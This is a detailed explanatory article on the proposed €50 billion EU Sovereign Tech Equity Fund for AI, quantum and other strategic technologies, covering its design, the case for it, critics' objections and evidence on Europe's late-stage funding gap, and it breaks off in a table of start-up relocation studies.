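According to Kommersant, one official described the plan as stable, long-term investment in risky assets, the complete opposite of what the EU normally does. A typical private fund runs for about ten years and has to sell its shares before it closes, which is a tight schedule for a company building a new type of computer or chip factory.

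A longer period gives such companies time, but it lowers the annual return unless their value keeps rising. A stake that doubles in value earns about 15 per cent a year if the fund sells it after five years, 7 per cent after ten and less than 5 per cent after fifteen. To earn 15 per cent a year over fifteen years, the fund would have to turn €500 million into more than €4 billion. Pension funds can wait that long, but they need a reason to accept a lower return than they could earn elsewhere.

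The closing date also affects who ends up owning the companies. A fund that must return its investors' money by a certain year may have to sell its stakes to the highest bidder, even if that is an American or Chinese group. The partners could avoid this with an "evergreen" fund, which has no closing date and reinvests the money from its sales. Investors would then need another way to get their money out, such as selling their share of the fund to another institution.

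The fund's influence over a foreign takeover would depend on its voting rights. A tenth of the shares normally carries a tenth of the votes, which is too few to stop a sale that the other owners want. The fund could negotiate a seat on the board, the right to match any offer, or a veto over sales to buyers outside the EU. Founders and private investors would have reason to resist a veto, because their shares are worth less if the company cannot be sold to its most interested buyers. If the fund insists on a veto, it may have to pay more for its shares.

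The Scaleup Europe Fund may admit non-European investors in its second fundraising round. If the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund did the same, lawyers would have to check that its stakes still counted as European under the Quantum Act's control test, because otherwise the companies it invests in could be disqualified. The stakes would probably still count if the foreign investors had no say in the fund's decisions.

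The choice of manager affects all these decisions. The EIB Group already works with every member state and has long experience of investing in funds, but it is mainly a lender and protects its high credit rating. A private firm would bring more experience with large stakes in companies but would expect a share of the profits. For the Scaleup Europe Fund, the Commission held an open competition and chose a private firm, EQT, which makes the investment decisions independently. A new public institution could also manage the fund, but it would have to hire a team before it could invest.

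Private investors will want to know who will manage the fund before they commit money. A new fund has no past results, so they will look at the returns its managers have earned for other investors.

### Which technologies qualify, and what the law says

Besides AI and quantum technology, the fund could cover chips, cybersecurity, biotechnology and other fields. According to Xinhua's account of the Commission's statement, the fund is for quantum and other technologies essential to the EU's technological sovereignty and economic security. Robotics, space and energy technology, which the Scaleup Europe Fund already covers, could all qualify. The Commission has not said how it would divide the money between industries. If the manager looked only for the best large investments, most of it would probably go to AI and chips.

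The phrase quoted from the draft covers only quantum companies and projects. If the final law did the same, using EU money to buy a stake in an AI or biotechnology company would probably require a legal basis in other legislation, such as the rules for the next budget's spending programmes.

Business Quarter reports that the Act would empower the Commission to establish the fund, whereas GeekRadar mentions only that the EU could take a stake. Both can be true if the Commission sets up the fund and the EU then becomes one of several investors, though the power to establish the fund would not oblige anyone to invest in it.

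### When it could start

Gupta says the fund would start by 2028 but doesn't attribute the date to a named official. The date fits the expected timing of the next long-term budget and the Quantum Act. However, "start" could mean that the fund legally exists, has begun to raise money or has made its first investment, and these stages can be more than a year apart.

The Scaleup Europe Fund is the best guide to how long the preparations take. The Commission was planning it in May 2025, the competition to manage it closed in February 2026, and the European Innovation Council Fund's board chose EQT in May 2026. The first investments followed that autumn, about 16 to 18 months after the plans became public. That was quick, and it helped that the organisers could place the fund within the European Innovation Council Fund's existing legal structure and that the Commission's €1 billion did not have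 to wait for a new long-term budget.

The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund has neither advantage and needs about ten times as much money as the Scaleup Europe Fund. If its partners waited for the Quantum Act and then took as long as the Scaleup Europe Fund did, the new fund would make its first investment around the end of 2029. They could save time by choosing a manager and negotiating with private investors while the Parliament and the Council work on the Act. The undecided budget is harder to work around, because large investors are unlikely to sign before they know how much public money will be invested alongside theirs.

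## The case for the fund

The Commission made its case for a European equity fund in June 2026, almost six months before it named the fund or set its size. It argued that countries that control critical technologies can put pressure on those that lack them, and that Europe buys most of its digital technology from abroad. It also argued that European research is strong, but that the companies that grow out of it often move away or sell to foreign buyers once they need hundreds of millions of euros. It concluded that private investors in Europe will not supply such sums alone, so a public investor that can wait many years for a return should join them. At the launch, Virkkunen also tied the fund to Europe's sovereignty and economic security, according to Blick's *L'UE veut un fonds souverain de 50 milliards pour l'IA* (2026).

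How much Europe should pay for independence is a political judgement, but most of the other steps in the argument are factual claims that evidence can support or undermine.

### From the Draghi report to the fund

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former Italian prime minister, gave the Commission a report on Europe's competitiveness in September 2024. He estimated that the EU needed an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year, and he doubted that private investors would finance most of it without public support. Stanciuc traces the fund to Draghi's call for far more spending on innovation. Draghi also blamed differing national rules for driving technology companies abroad, so the fund would carry out only part of his advice.

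The Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package of 3 June 2026 contains two draft laws. The Chips Act 2.0 would support a European plant for the most advanced chips, which could begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033, and would encourage European buyers to use European chips. The Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It would also sort cloud services into four levels of sovereignty, so that public bodies could choose stronger protection for more sensitive data. According to the Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, the big American cloud companies would qualify at the lowest level. Only about 1 per cent of public-sector data would need the highest level, which requires full EU control.

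Both laws strengthen the case for the fund because they would create customers. An investor has little reason to put €500 million into a European chip company if nobody in Europe plans to buy its chips.

The idea for the fund appears in the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), the policy paper that accompanied the two laws. It proposes a "co-investment anchor", a large investor whose commitment encourages others to join. The paper gives no amount, but Romano, in *EU focuses on artificial intelligence and chips*, assumed the fund would need tens of billions of euros.

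The June paper also gives the Commission's views at the time on some points that officials have since left open. The fund would invest on the same terms as private investors, mainly in infrastructure and in companies too large for the existing schemes. A single injection of public money might be enough, because the fund would reinvest its profits. The Commission was also willing to consider borrowing to enlarge the fund and letting small savers buy into it.

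### Dependence as a weakness

Virkkunen presented the package with the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*, she said that the EU relies on foreign providers for over 80 per cent of its digital products, services and infrastructure, a figure the Commission takes from Draghi. A foreign government could, for example, block exports to Europe or demand data that one of its companies holds there. In the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), von der Leyen said that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" to keep hospitals and energy grids running.

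Dependence also has slower effects. The Commission argues in its *Questions and answers on the Technological Sovereignty Package* that regulators struggle to inspect systems that run abroad under foreign law, and that whoever builds the infrastructure also shapes the technical standards.

The Commission's main recent example is Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands with a Chinese owner, Wingtech. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took powers over the company's decisions because it feared that production and know-how would move to China. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes at its Chinese plant. These chips are cheap and simple, but each car needs hundreds of them, and carmakers warned that they might have to stop production.

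The Nexperia case is good evidence that a government will use a supply chain as a weapon. It also fits the worry about foreign takeovers, since the Dutch company NXP sold Nexperia to Chinese investors in 2017. It is much weaker evidence about AI and quantum start-ups, because the bottleneck was a factory that packages ordinary chips.

The 80 per cent figure has a similar limit. It measures how much Europe gets from abroad, but not which suppliers Europe could replace within a year or how much other countries depend on Europe in return (chipmakers everywhere need ASML's machines, for instance). Researchers can measure both, but supporters and critics will still disagree about how likely a future American government is to cut off an ally, because nobody can measure that.

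### Companies that outgrow European money

The Commission says Europe is losing more and more of its growing AI and quantum companies, and that EU venture capital funds raise only 5 per cent of the world total. An official said at the launch that quantum companies often get the money to expand from outside Europe, according to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*.

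Foreign investment can draw a company abroad even if no investor demands a move. *One fund to scale them all* (2026), a paper on the Scaleup Europe Fund by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, explains how. In each funding round, a lead investor negotiates the terms, brings in other investors and often takes a seat on the board. It also offers advice and business contacts, which are most useful near its own offices. A company whose lead investor is in California therefore has good reason to open its next office there, and perhaps to move its headquarters later. Foreign investors lead 82 per cent of the deals in which European companies raise money to expand. Supporters argue that if the fund led some of these rounds, companies would have similar reasons to expand in Europe and keep their headquarters there.

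Quantum companies also face what CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, calls the "valley of death". Buyers want a mature product before they order, and investors want credible prospects of revenue before they pay to develop the product to that stage. In March 2026, CEPS proposed setting up an EU fund for quantum companies within InvestEU.

This step of the argument is the easiest to test, because researchers can count the companies that left and ask what they lacked. A founder who moved to be near American customers would probably have left even with €500 million in European funding.

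### What private investors leave out

Virkkunen said in June that taxpayers "cannot foot this bill alone" and called on private investors to contribute more. Economists have several reasons to expect that private investors would still invest too little on their own.

One argument for the fund is that investors cannot collect all the benefits of a new technology. Suppose a company needs €500 million to develop a way of linking quantum chips. Investors who expect to get back only €450 million in today's money will decline. But other companies would copy parts of the design, and the engineers would take what they learned to later jobs. If these spillovers are worth €200 million, the project would produce €650 million of benefits for €500 million. Europe gains the full €200 million only if the companies that copy the design are European.

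Another reason is that most private funds last ten years, and some technology companies take longer to pay off. Suppose a venture fund puts €200 million into a company that makes chip equipment. In year ten the factory is still unfinished and the stake would sell for €300 million, a return of about 4 per cent a year. In year sixteen the stake would be worth €2 billion, a return of over 15 per cent a year. The fund could in theory sell in year ten to a more patient investor at a price that reflects the later value. But Europe has few investors who can afford such a large stake, so the venture fund may never invest, or the company may end up with an American owner.

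Security is the hardest benefit to charge for. If Europe has its own supplier of a critical technology, a foreign government gains less by threatening to cut Europe off. This makes every bank and hospital safer, including those that still buy from America, but the European supplier cannot charge them for that safety. Its profits therefore understate its value to Europe. This is also one reason governments pay for military defence.

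The fund the Commission described in June fits the argument about time much better than the arguments about spillovers and security. If it invests on the same terms as private investors, it should turn down the quantum project for the same reason they do. It could back the chip-equipment company, which will be profitable and only needs an owner who can wait. To support projects whose main benefits go to others, public investors would have to accept lower returns than private ones, or Europe would have to use grants.

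The Jacques Delors Centre recognises this tension in the Scaleup Europe Fund. Too much political direction would turn that fund into a subsidy scheme that private investors avoid, and too little would leave it backing companies that could have raised the money anyway. The Centre recommends that the Commission limit the fund to risky, expensive technologies of strategic importance and that an independent manager pick the companies. Investors in the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund could agree on similar rules, but only evidence can show whether those rules would change what it invests in.

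### Why the EU, and why now

Supporters want an EU fund because the benefits of such investment cross borders. If the Netherlands pays to keep a chip supplier, German carmakers gain without contributing, so each government is tempted to spend too little. The Commission cites the International Monetary Fund, which in spring 2026 called for treating investment in digital innovation, energy and defence as a European public good and financing it jointly.

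It also compares Europe with countries that already have large state investors. Chinese sovereign wealth funds hold about $2.4 trillion, while those in the EU hold $80 billion. This comparison exaggerates the gap in technology funding, since much of the Chinese total is foreign-currency reserves that the state invests abroad.

The argument for acting quickly is that delay makes catching up more expensive. As AI and cloud platforms grow, their costs fall and they collect more data, which helps them win more customers. The Commission believes Europe can still build platforms of that size, but the chance is passing as companies sign long contracts and choose where to build. Europe has already lost ground in cloud computing, where European providers' share of the EU market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered, while three American companies hold over 70 per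 cent.

That history is consistent with the Commission's theory, though European providers could also have lost customers because their services were worse. The theory is still a guess for quantum computing, because no company has yet built a platform large enough to lock customers in.

### What the €500 billion would pay for

Von der Leyen estimates that Europe needs to invest at least €500 billion in computing capacity, but the EU has not adopted that sum as a funding goal, according to EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026). trend.at reported that the money would come from private investors and the EU's next long-term budget.

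The Commission's June figures are the nearest thing to a breakdown.

| Purpose | Estimated need |
| --- | --- |
| Data centres, by 2036 | €200 billion |
| Chips, by 2035 | €120 billion |
| Other cloud and AI initiatives, including public AI computing centres | €100 billion |
| Open-source software, over seven years | €2 billion |
| Total | €422 billion |

The other €78 billion might be for Europe's own advanced AI models, which von der Leyen mentioned in Dublin but which are not listed separately in the June figures. The €320 billion total in Agence Europe's *€320 billion needed over 10 years to strengthen EU's autonomy* comes from a draft of the package and covers only data centres and chips.

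If the €500 billion is an updated version of these figures, most of it would pay for buildings, computers and chip factories. The Commission expects private companies to pay for most of the data centres. In that case, the fund would also invest in fields the estimate leaves out, such as biotechnology, so its €50 billion could not simply be counted as a tenth of what Europe needs. A €1 billion stake in a drug company, for example, might serve the fund's aims well but would not count towards the €500 billion.

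In June the Commission hoped that a European equity fund would mobilise "hundreds of billions" of private money. Even €200 billion would be a lot for a €50 billion fund. The fund itself would include €42.9 billion of private money, so outside investors would have to add the other €157 billion, about €3 for every euro the fund invested.

### Who supports it

More governments and politicians have publicly supported technological sovereignty than the fund. In January 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution calling for an industrial policy covering everything from chips to AI (European Commission, 2026). In September, France and the Netherlands backed the Tech Sovereignty Package as a starting point. They also supported "targeted and proportionate" preferences for European content in public purchasing and better protection of sensitive data against foreign laws that reach into Europe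 (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), but neither their text nor the Parliament's resolution commits anyone to the fund.

Macron has gone further than other leaders by backing the €50 billion figure. On 2 December his office, the Élysée, published a joint call, the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). The same day, it announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research on sovereign AI. France can also press for the fund in the budget talks.

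## The objections to the fund

Some critics of the fund would rather the EU reformed its markets and left investing to private funds. Many quantum companies want more public money, but as grants and orders rather than equity. Other critics could accept a public fund but worry about who would choose the companies, or about the foreign partners that the Quantum Act would exclude.

Before the fund was proposed, critics made many of these arguments about the Scaleup Europe Fund, the June laws or early plans for the Quantum Act, so they don't all fit the November proposal equally well.

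### The first reactions

Much of the quantum sector met on 30 November at the European Quantum Technologies Conference in Dublin. Virkkunen told the audience that the industry should be worth more than €150 billion worldwide by 2040 and that the coming years would decide whether Europe "becomes a true quantum industrial power". Stanciuc reports that another Commission official called the proposal Europe's "one big shot".

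Speakers from the sector backed the Act but worried about supplies. Lene Oddershede of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of science, wanted more attention to quantum materials, several of which Europe does not produce. Oddershede also said that Europe cannot yet do without foreign chips and partners, and that its borders were getting "a bit too tight" to let them in. Cécile Perrault of the European Quantum Industry Consortium (QuIC) called the proposal "great" but objected to restrictions on critical components.

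Praise from this audience is weak evidence for the fund, since many attendees could benefit from it. Their complaints deserve more weight because the attendees want the Act to pass, but those complaints are about the Act's supply rules and have little to do with the fund.

Commentators who write for investors and businesses paid more attention to the money. On the day of the launch, *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* told fund managers that a well-designed fund could bring private investors into large funding rounds, but a badly run one could "distort pricing or crowd out private funds". Four days later Gupta, the founding editor of a small business site, predicted that the fund would be smaller and start later than announced. In Gupta's view, the EU meets its industrial targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and misses them when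 it relies on private money. Gupta's objection is to how the Commission plans to finance the fund, so it would be much weaker if governments supplied most of the €50 billion.

### Reform the market first

*Public Money, Private Capital*, a 0100 Conferences newsletter for investors in private funds, says that "Europe does not lack savings". European pension funds manage more than €3 trillion but have put only about 0.12 per cent of it, or €3.6 billion, into venture and growth capital. Pension funds and insurers together supply about 7 per cent of Europe's venture capital, compared with about 20 per cent in the United States. If European pension funds moved another 1.4 per cent of their assets into growing companies, they would provide as much as the EU fund hopes to raise from all its private investors, without any public money.

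Early investors need a way to sell their shares, and they pay more for them today if they expect a good price when the company lists on an exchange. Many growing European companies choose American exchanges, where more investors know how to value a technology company that doesn't yet make a profit. The Jacques Delors Centre warns that a company can get through its expensive growth years with European money and still leave Europe afterwards by listing in New York or selling to a foreign group.

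Differences in national company law add to the cost. If a Lithuanian start-up employs engineers in Spain and wants to raise money from a German fund, the fund has to pay lawyers who understand Lithuanian shares, and the start-up has to find out how Spain taxes the engineers' share options. An American start-up can incorporate in Delaware, whose company law investors across the country already know.

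On this view, the fund treats a symptom, because a company that receives €500 million from it would still face 27 sets of rules and would probably still get a better price in New York. Reformers can point to the United States, where the government clarified in 1979 that pension funds could invest some of their money in venture capital. According to the economists Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner, investors put about $424 million into new venture funds in 1978 and more than $4 billion in 1986, when over half of the money came from pension funds. Congress had also cut the tax on investment profits, so the rule change was not the only cause.

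### How far the reforms have got

In March 2026, the Commission proposed "EU Inc.", an optional legal form that would let companies use one set of rules across the EU instead of choosing among 27. Founders could register online within 48 hours for less than €100, and employees would pay tax on their share options only when they sold the shares. Most national employment and tax law would stay the same. The Commission asked the Parliament and the Council to agree on the proposal by the end of 2026. Even if they meet that deadline, national registers would need time to prepare before companies could use the new form.

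The reforms of savings and finance come under the savings and investments union, a strategy that the Commission published in March 2025. It aims to move some of the roughly €10 trillion that European households keep in bank deposits into investments, and to make it easier to invest across borders. The parts most relevant to young technology companies are at different stages:

| Reform | What it would change | Stage |
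| --- | --- | --- |
| Pensions | Enrol workers automatically in pension funds, and give those funds more freedom to invest in young companies | The Commission issued recommendations and draft laws in November 2025 |
| Insurance | Let more long-term shareholdings qualify for lower capital requirements | The revised rules apply from 30 January 2027 |
| Stock exchanges | Let founders keep extra votes when they list on certain smaller markets | Member states had until 5 December 2026 to write this into national law |
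| Supervision | Put the largest cross-border exchanges under one EU authority | The Commission proposed this in December 2025 |

Capital rules can hold back investment by insurers. An insurer that buys €100 million of unlisted shares normally has to set aside about €49 million of its own capital in case they lose value, but only about €22 million if the shares qualify as a long-term investment. Few insurers have used the lower rate because the conditions were hard to meet. The insurance reform loosens those conditions.

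Pension reform could release much more money but will take longest. In Germany, France and Italy, workers' contributions mostly pay for today's pensions, leaving little to invest. The Netherlands alone holds more than half of the euro area's pension fund assets. The EU can recommend that other countries build similar funds, but national parliaments would have to pass the laws, and the new funds would take decades to grow.

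Legal changes are also not enough if investors lack experience. In a German survey that the Jacques Delors Centre cites, both venture funds and large institutions named this lack of experience as one of the main obstacles. France and Germany have responded with schemes called Tibi and WIN, in which institutions promise to invest in venture funds and gain expertise as they do.

### A bridge until the reforms work

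Supporters of a public fund generally want these reforms too. The Jacques Delors Centre recommends most of them and describes the Scaleup Europe Fund as a "bridge instrument" for companies that need money before the reforms take effect. A quantum company, for example, could run out of money years before a reformed pension system starts buying shares.

They can also argue that reform alone would not keep the money in Europe. A Dutch pension fund with more freedom to buy technology shares may well buy American ones, because most large technology companies are American. A European fund would at least commit its investors to European companies.

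Recent pledges suggest that institutions will invest more before the reforms are complete. According to The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026), fourteen institutions, including the Dutch pension manager APG and the Spanish banks Santander and BBVA, said on 9 November that they intended to invest more than €8 billion in growing European technology companies. The announcement accompanied a new round of the European Tech Champions Initiative, to which seven member states are committing about €2 billion. However, the institutions have only declared an intention, and supporters of reform could reply that this money is coming without the €50 billion fund.

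The bridge argument is stronger for the Scaleup Europe Fund, which is already investing, than for the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund. If the new fund makes its first investment around the end of 2029, the insurance rules will have applied for almost three years, and companies may be able to use EU Inc. The fund would still be useful if pension reform remained decades away, but it could also do harm if governments used it as a reason to postpone politically difficult reforms.

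The main question in the dispute is why companies leave. If most leave because they cannot raise enough money, the fund addresses the cause directly. If they leave for a larger market, simpler rules or a better stock exchange, they will probably do so even with the fund as a shareholder.

### Leave the choice of companies to private investors

Other critics accept that European companies need more capital but doubt that governments should help decide who gets it. The Jacques Delors Centre reported that a large majority of experts saw a risk that very large public funds would distort the venture capital market, according to The Next Web's *Europe is pouring tens of billions of public money into VC*. The experts feared that political direction would make such funds lose the commercial judgement that private investors bring.

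This could happen through prices. Private investors might value a company at €2 billion and offer €500 million for new shares, which would give them 20 per cent of a company then worth €2.5 billion. A public fund under pressure to support European technology might offer the same €500 million for only 10 per cent, which would value the company at €5 billion. The founders would take the public offer. If the company were later sold for €3 billion, the public fund would receive €300 million and lose €200 million, while the private investors would have made a profit of €100 million.

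The public money in this example adds nothing to the company's budget, because the company would have had €500 million anyway. It also deprives the private investors of a good investment. They can invest in something else, so Europe does not lose the whole amount. But if a public fund regularly outbids them, their returns will fall and they will find it harder to raise their next fund. Europe would then have fewer of the private investors it wants.

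The fund's size makes this worry reasonable. If it invested €30 billion over seven years, it would spend about €4.3 billion a year. That is only 6 or 7 per cent of the €66 billion that The Next Web reports for the European venture market in 2025, but the fund would concentrate on the few very large rounds, where it could easily be the biggest investor. The Next Web also notes that most studies of public venture capital predate today's large programmes, so good results from a small public fund may not carry over to a €50 billion one.

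The other concern is that political pressure might lead the fund to back the best company in each country instead of the best companies in Europe. The fund could probably back only 30 to 60 companies, and each of the 27 contributing governments will have to explain to its own voters what they got for the money. CEPS (2026) made a related point about the quantum budget, warning that "diluting efforts across 27 Member States is the surest way to lose". CEPS itself proposed an EU fund for quantum companies, but it wants the money to go to the few places that are already strong.

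Supporters reply that an independent manager could choose the companies, as EQT does for the Scaleup Europe Fund. The Jacques Delors Centre wants that fund to spread its money across countries only where this reduces risk. Supporters can also say that the new fund would displace few private European funds, because it would mostly make investments too large for most of them.

An independent manager would reduce political pressure but would not settle who sets the price. To protect taxpayers from overpaying, the fund could agree to invest only when a private investor leads the round and negotiates the valuation. But the fund would then give up leading rounds itself, one of the main advantages supporters hope for. If the fund does lead rounds, the Commission will influence prices.

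This disagreement depends on how state investors have behaved elsewhere, especially whether they back companies that private investors would have funded anyway and whether independent managers prevent political interference. The Commission has not yet published the fund's rules on either point.

### Customers and grants before shareholders

Many young companies need a customer more urgently than a shareholder. They can get stuck in the "valley of death", where investors wait for orders and buyers wait for a proven product. GeekRadar writes that "a cheque alone can leave both parties waiting for the other to move". A company may get further by testing its product at a facility that buyers trust and then getting an order from a public body.

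An order also benefits the government, which gets a working device as well as a stronger supplier and can find out whether the product is useful before the company builds a factory. However, public bodies may end up with expensive machines they do not need.

DigitalEurope set out a detailed version of this view in *Quantum Act* (2025), almost a year before the fund. DigitalEurope is a technology trade association whose members include large American companies as well as European ones. It called European quantum investment "too small and too scattered" and asked for a joint EU system for buying critical technologies. It also preferred grants to the loans the EU offers in its first Grand Challenge, because quantum hardware takes years to develop and a company may be unable to repay a loan.

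Its model is PROQCIMA, a French programme that offers up to €500 million over ten years to five companies building quantum computers. The government reviews progress every two years and continues to support only the most promising machines. The companies do not have to repay the money or give up shares.

Founders care a lot about not having to sell shares. If a company sells a fifth of itself in each of four funding rounds, its original owners keep only 41 per cent (0.8⁴), before they have built a factory. A grant for the earliest and riskiest work would let them keep a larger share and sell it later at a higher price. But the public gives up any profit when it awards a grant, so supporters of equity regard grants as a poor way to finance companies that may become very valuable.

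DigitalEurope wanted the European Innovation Council to take larger stakes in companies, decide within three months and reserve some money for quantum companies. Its members might therefore welcome the fund, although investments of €300 million or more are far larger than most quantum companies can use. The fund could also do little directly for the suppliers that Oddershede and Perrault worry about, since a producer of special lasers or very pure silicon may need only €20 million for new equipment.

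AI companies have the opposite problem, since even €50 billion is small compared with the cost of computing power. If the whole sum went into data centres, it would cover a quarter of the €200 billion that the Commission expects them to need by 2036. AI companies also spend much of the money they raise on computing, and most of the chips come from the American company Nvidia, so part of the fund's investment in European companies would leave Europe almost at once.

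Research funders worry that the focus on industry could leave too little money for the science behind it. QuantERA, a network of national bodies that fund quantum research, supports the Act but warned that paying too little attention to research would open a gap between discoveries and their industrial use. An equity fund cannot close that gap because it buys shares in companies, and basic research does not produce companies to invest in.

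Supporters reply that the Commission has also proposed grants, test facilities and public purchases, so the fund does not have to meet every need. A company with a full order book can still fail if it cannot pay for a factory. The reply is sound as long as the other measures receive money, but the Quantum Act sets none aside. Critics and supporters would learn most from finding out whether companies that failed or stopped growing had customers waiting but no money to expand, or had money but nobody to sell to.

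### The warning against early regulation

DigitalEurope also warned the EU in December 2025 against regulating quantum technology too soon. Much of the technology is still at an early stage, and rules written now "could freeze business models" before anybody knows which products will succeed. DigitalEurope pointed to the proposed delays to the AI Act and recommended relying on existing laws until commercial uses stabilise. ECIPE, a free-market think tank, drew the same lesson from the AI Act earlier in 2025 in *realigning quantum strategy*. BDI, the German industry federation, was milder. Its *Recommendations on the EU Quantum Act* (2025) welcomed the plan for an Act but asked the Commission not to add bureaucracy.

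The Commission seems to have avoided most of what critics feared, since the draft contains few rules on how people may use quantum technology. It also includes deadlines for post-quantum cryptography, which DigitalEurope had asked for. The critics' warning now applies mainly to the purchasing rules. Proving who controls a company and each of its subcontractors takes time and legal fees, which a large company can absorb more easily than a start-up.

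### Keep the door open to useful partners

The last objection is to the preference for EU-controlled companies. It concerns the Quantum Act more than the fund, which has no ownership rules yet. But the Act would reduce foreign competition for public orders, which would make shares in European quantum companies more attractive to the fund and its private investors.

Critics mainly argue that European quantum technology still depends on foreign parts and knowledge. In 2025, for example, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Denmark's state investment fund ordered a quantum computer called Magne from two American companies, Atom Computing and Microsoft, so that Nordic researchers and companies could start using an advanced machine soon. If the Act had applied to that purchase, and the United States had not been an approved partner, the buyers would have had to choose a European machine or wait for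 one.

Rules on components could hurt the European companies that the Act is meant to help. A company that builds its computer around an American control system would have to redesign the computer if the Commission put that system on its list. The redesign might take a year, and the European replacement might be worse. Its American competitors could keep buying the best parts from anywhere, including Europe.

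Other countries could also respond by favoring their own suppliers. Bluefors, the Finnish maker of refrigerators for quantum computers, sells to American companies and laboratories. If the United States did this, Bluefors could lose far more business there than it would gain from European public buyers.

Opponents of the preference have different interests. DigitalEurope wants more cooperation with "trusted international partners", some of which are the home countries of its members. Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, called the June package the most consequential step yet in Europe's digital agenda, but they wrote before the Commission presented the fund or the Quantum Act. Chinese state media called the purchasing rule discriminatory soon after the launch. Oddershede and Perrault are harder to dismiss as defenders of foreign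 business, because they speak for a European foundation and the European quantum industry.

Supporters point out that a foreign government can order a company under its control to stop supplying Europe, however good its products are. They add that the United States and China both favour their own companies in sensitive public purchases, so European companies already face barriers abroad. The Act also allows for approved partners, which could include Japan, Canada or the United States. If the EU approved such partners quickly and kept the list of restricted components short, much of the critics' case would no longer apply.

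Much of this reply assumes that European ownership protects companies from foreign pressure. But a European company that relies on American chips or Russian helium-3 can still lose its supplies overnight, whoever owns it. European ownership does protect against some kinds of foreign pressure, and the dispute is about how many of them matter in practice and how much this protection would raise prices and slow progress in Europe.

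## Whether lack of capital is what holds European companies back

European technology companies raise far less late-stage capital than American ones, whichever way researchers measure it. The Commission infers that good companies are going without money. But the gap could also exist because investors find fewer companies worth large sums in Europe, in which case a new fund would mostly push up the price of those companies.

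### The size of the gap

Investors put about €15 billion a year into late-stage companies in Europe and €85 billion in the United States, according to the European Investment Fund's *European Tech Champions Initiative*, a leaflet inviting governments and institutions to join the programme of the same name. The leaflet calls the €70 billion difference an annual funding gap. The Jacques Delors Centre gives figures of $21.3 billion for the EU and about $133 billion for the United States. In both comparisons, the American total is about six times the European one. The American economy is about one and a half times as large as the EU's, so relative to the size of each economy, the ratio is about four to one.

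Europe has fewer companies ready for late-stage money than the United States, so the €70 billion does not measure unmet need. The Jacques Delors Centre counts around 80 per cent fewer scaleups (fast-growing companies past the start-up stage) and 85 per cent fewer unicorns (start-ups worth more than $1 billion), and finds that late-stage investment is 84 per cent lower. On these figures, late-stage investment per scaleup in the EU is about four-fifths of the US level, and investment per unicorn is slightly higher than in the United States.

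This doesn't prove that Europe has enough money, because a company usually becomes a unicorn by raising a large round, so a shortage of capital would itself reduce the number of unicorns. The European Investment Bank's *The scale-up gap* (2024) avoids part of this problem by following individual venture-backed EU companies that reached the scaleup phase after 2013. After ten years they had raised 50 per cent less than similar companies in San Francisco, according to Silicon Canals' *European scale-ups raise 50% less capital than their San Francisco peers*. But San Francisco is the easiest place in the world to raise venture capital, and a company in Ohio might also raise less than a similar one there.

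Even if the whole €70 billion were a shortage of capital, the fund's investments of €4.3 billion a year would fill only about 6 per cent of it.

### Quantum funding and the two figures of 5 per cent

American quantum start-ups raised about €7 billion from private investors in 2025, while EU ones raised €1.1 billion, according to figures that Stanciuc reports from the proposal. The ratio is again about six to one, so quantum companies seem to share the general European problem. A few very large rounds also account for much of the American total. In September 2025 alone, PsiQuantum raised $1 billion and Quantinuum $600 million, together more than all the EU's quantum start-ups raised that year.

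Two different figures put Europe's share of funding at about 5 per cent, and press reports often mix them up. The EU raises 5 per cent of the world's venture capital across all industries, compared with 52 per cent for the United States and 40 per cent for China, according to the Commission's *EU startup and scaleup strategy*. European companies also receive about 5 per cent of the world's private quantum funding, according to a Commission press release of July 2025, reproduced in the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *Commission launches strategy to make Europe quantum leader by 2030*. American companies receive about 50 per cent of that funding.

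The near-identical numbers are easy to confuse. Stanciuc's report of Virkkunen's press conference quotes the 5 and 50 per cent as shares of "global private funding", without mentioning quantum. IT-Online wrote that 5 per cent of private capital goes to European quantum computing companies, which, taken literally, would be an enormous sum.

The 5 per cent figure for quantum also fits poorly with the 2025 amounts. If €7 billion was half of the world total, the EU's €1.1 billion was about 8 per cent. The lower figure probably comes from an earlier year or uses a different definition of Europe.

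Public funding, by contrast, is higher in Europe, where governments have announced €8.6 billion for quantum technology, compared with €5.3 billion in the United States. The separate figure of €11 billion over five years includes nearly €2 billion from the EU, according to Design & Reuse's *Europe prepares its Quantum Act* (2025). That leaves about €9 billion from the member states, so the €8.6 billion probably covers only national programmes. The two totals overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. Neither is annual, so neither is directly comparable with the €1.1 billion that private investors supplied in one year.

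Europe also has about a third of the world's quantum companies. If they share roughly 8 per cent of the world's private investment in the field, the average European company gets about a quarter of the world average. Generous public funding has evidently helped create many quantum companies, but it has not persuaded private investors to finance them on an American scale.

### How many companies leave, and when

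Several researchers have counted the companies that move abroad. *New evidence on startup relocation* (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, has the largest recent count. Three economists in Munich did a similar count, which their research centre, CEFS, summarises in *Venture Capital and the International Relocation of Startups*. The EIB Institute describes a student project on companies worth between $500 million and $10 billion. The usual figure for unicorns comes from the Draghi report, and the European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) repeats it.

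| Companies counted | Share that moved abroad | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost 17,000 European start-ups with venture capital | 3.3 to 4.3 per cent | Domnick and colleagues |
| 11,000 start-ups with venture capital in 17 European countries | 6 per cent | CEFS |
| 563 scaleups in the EU, the United States and Britain | 11 per cent | EIB Institute |
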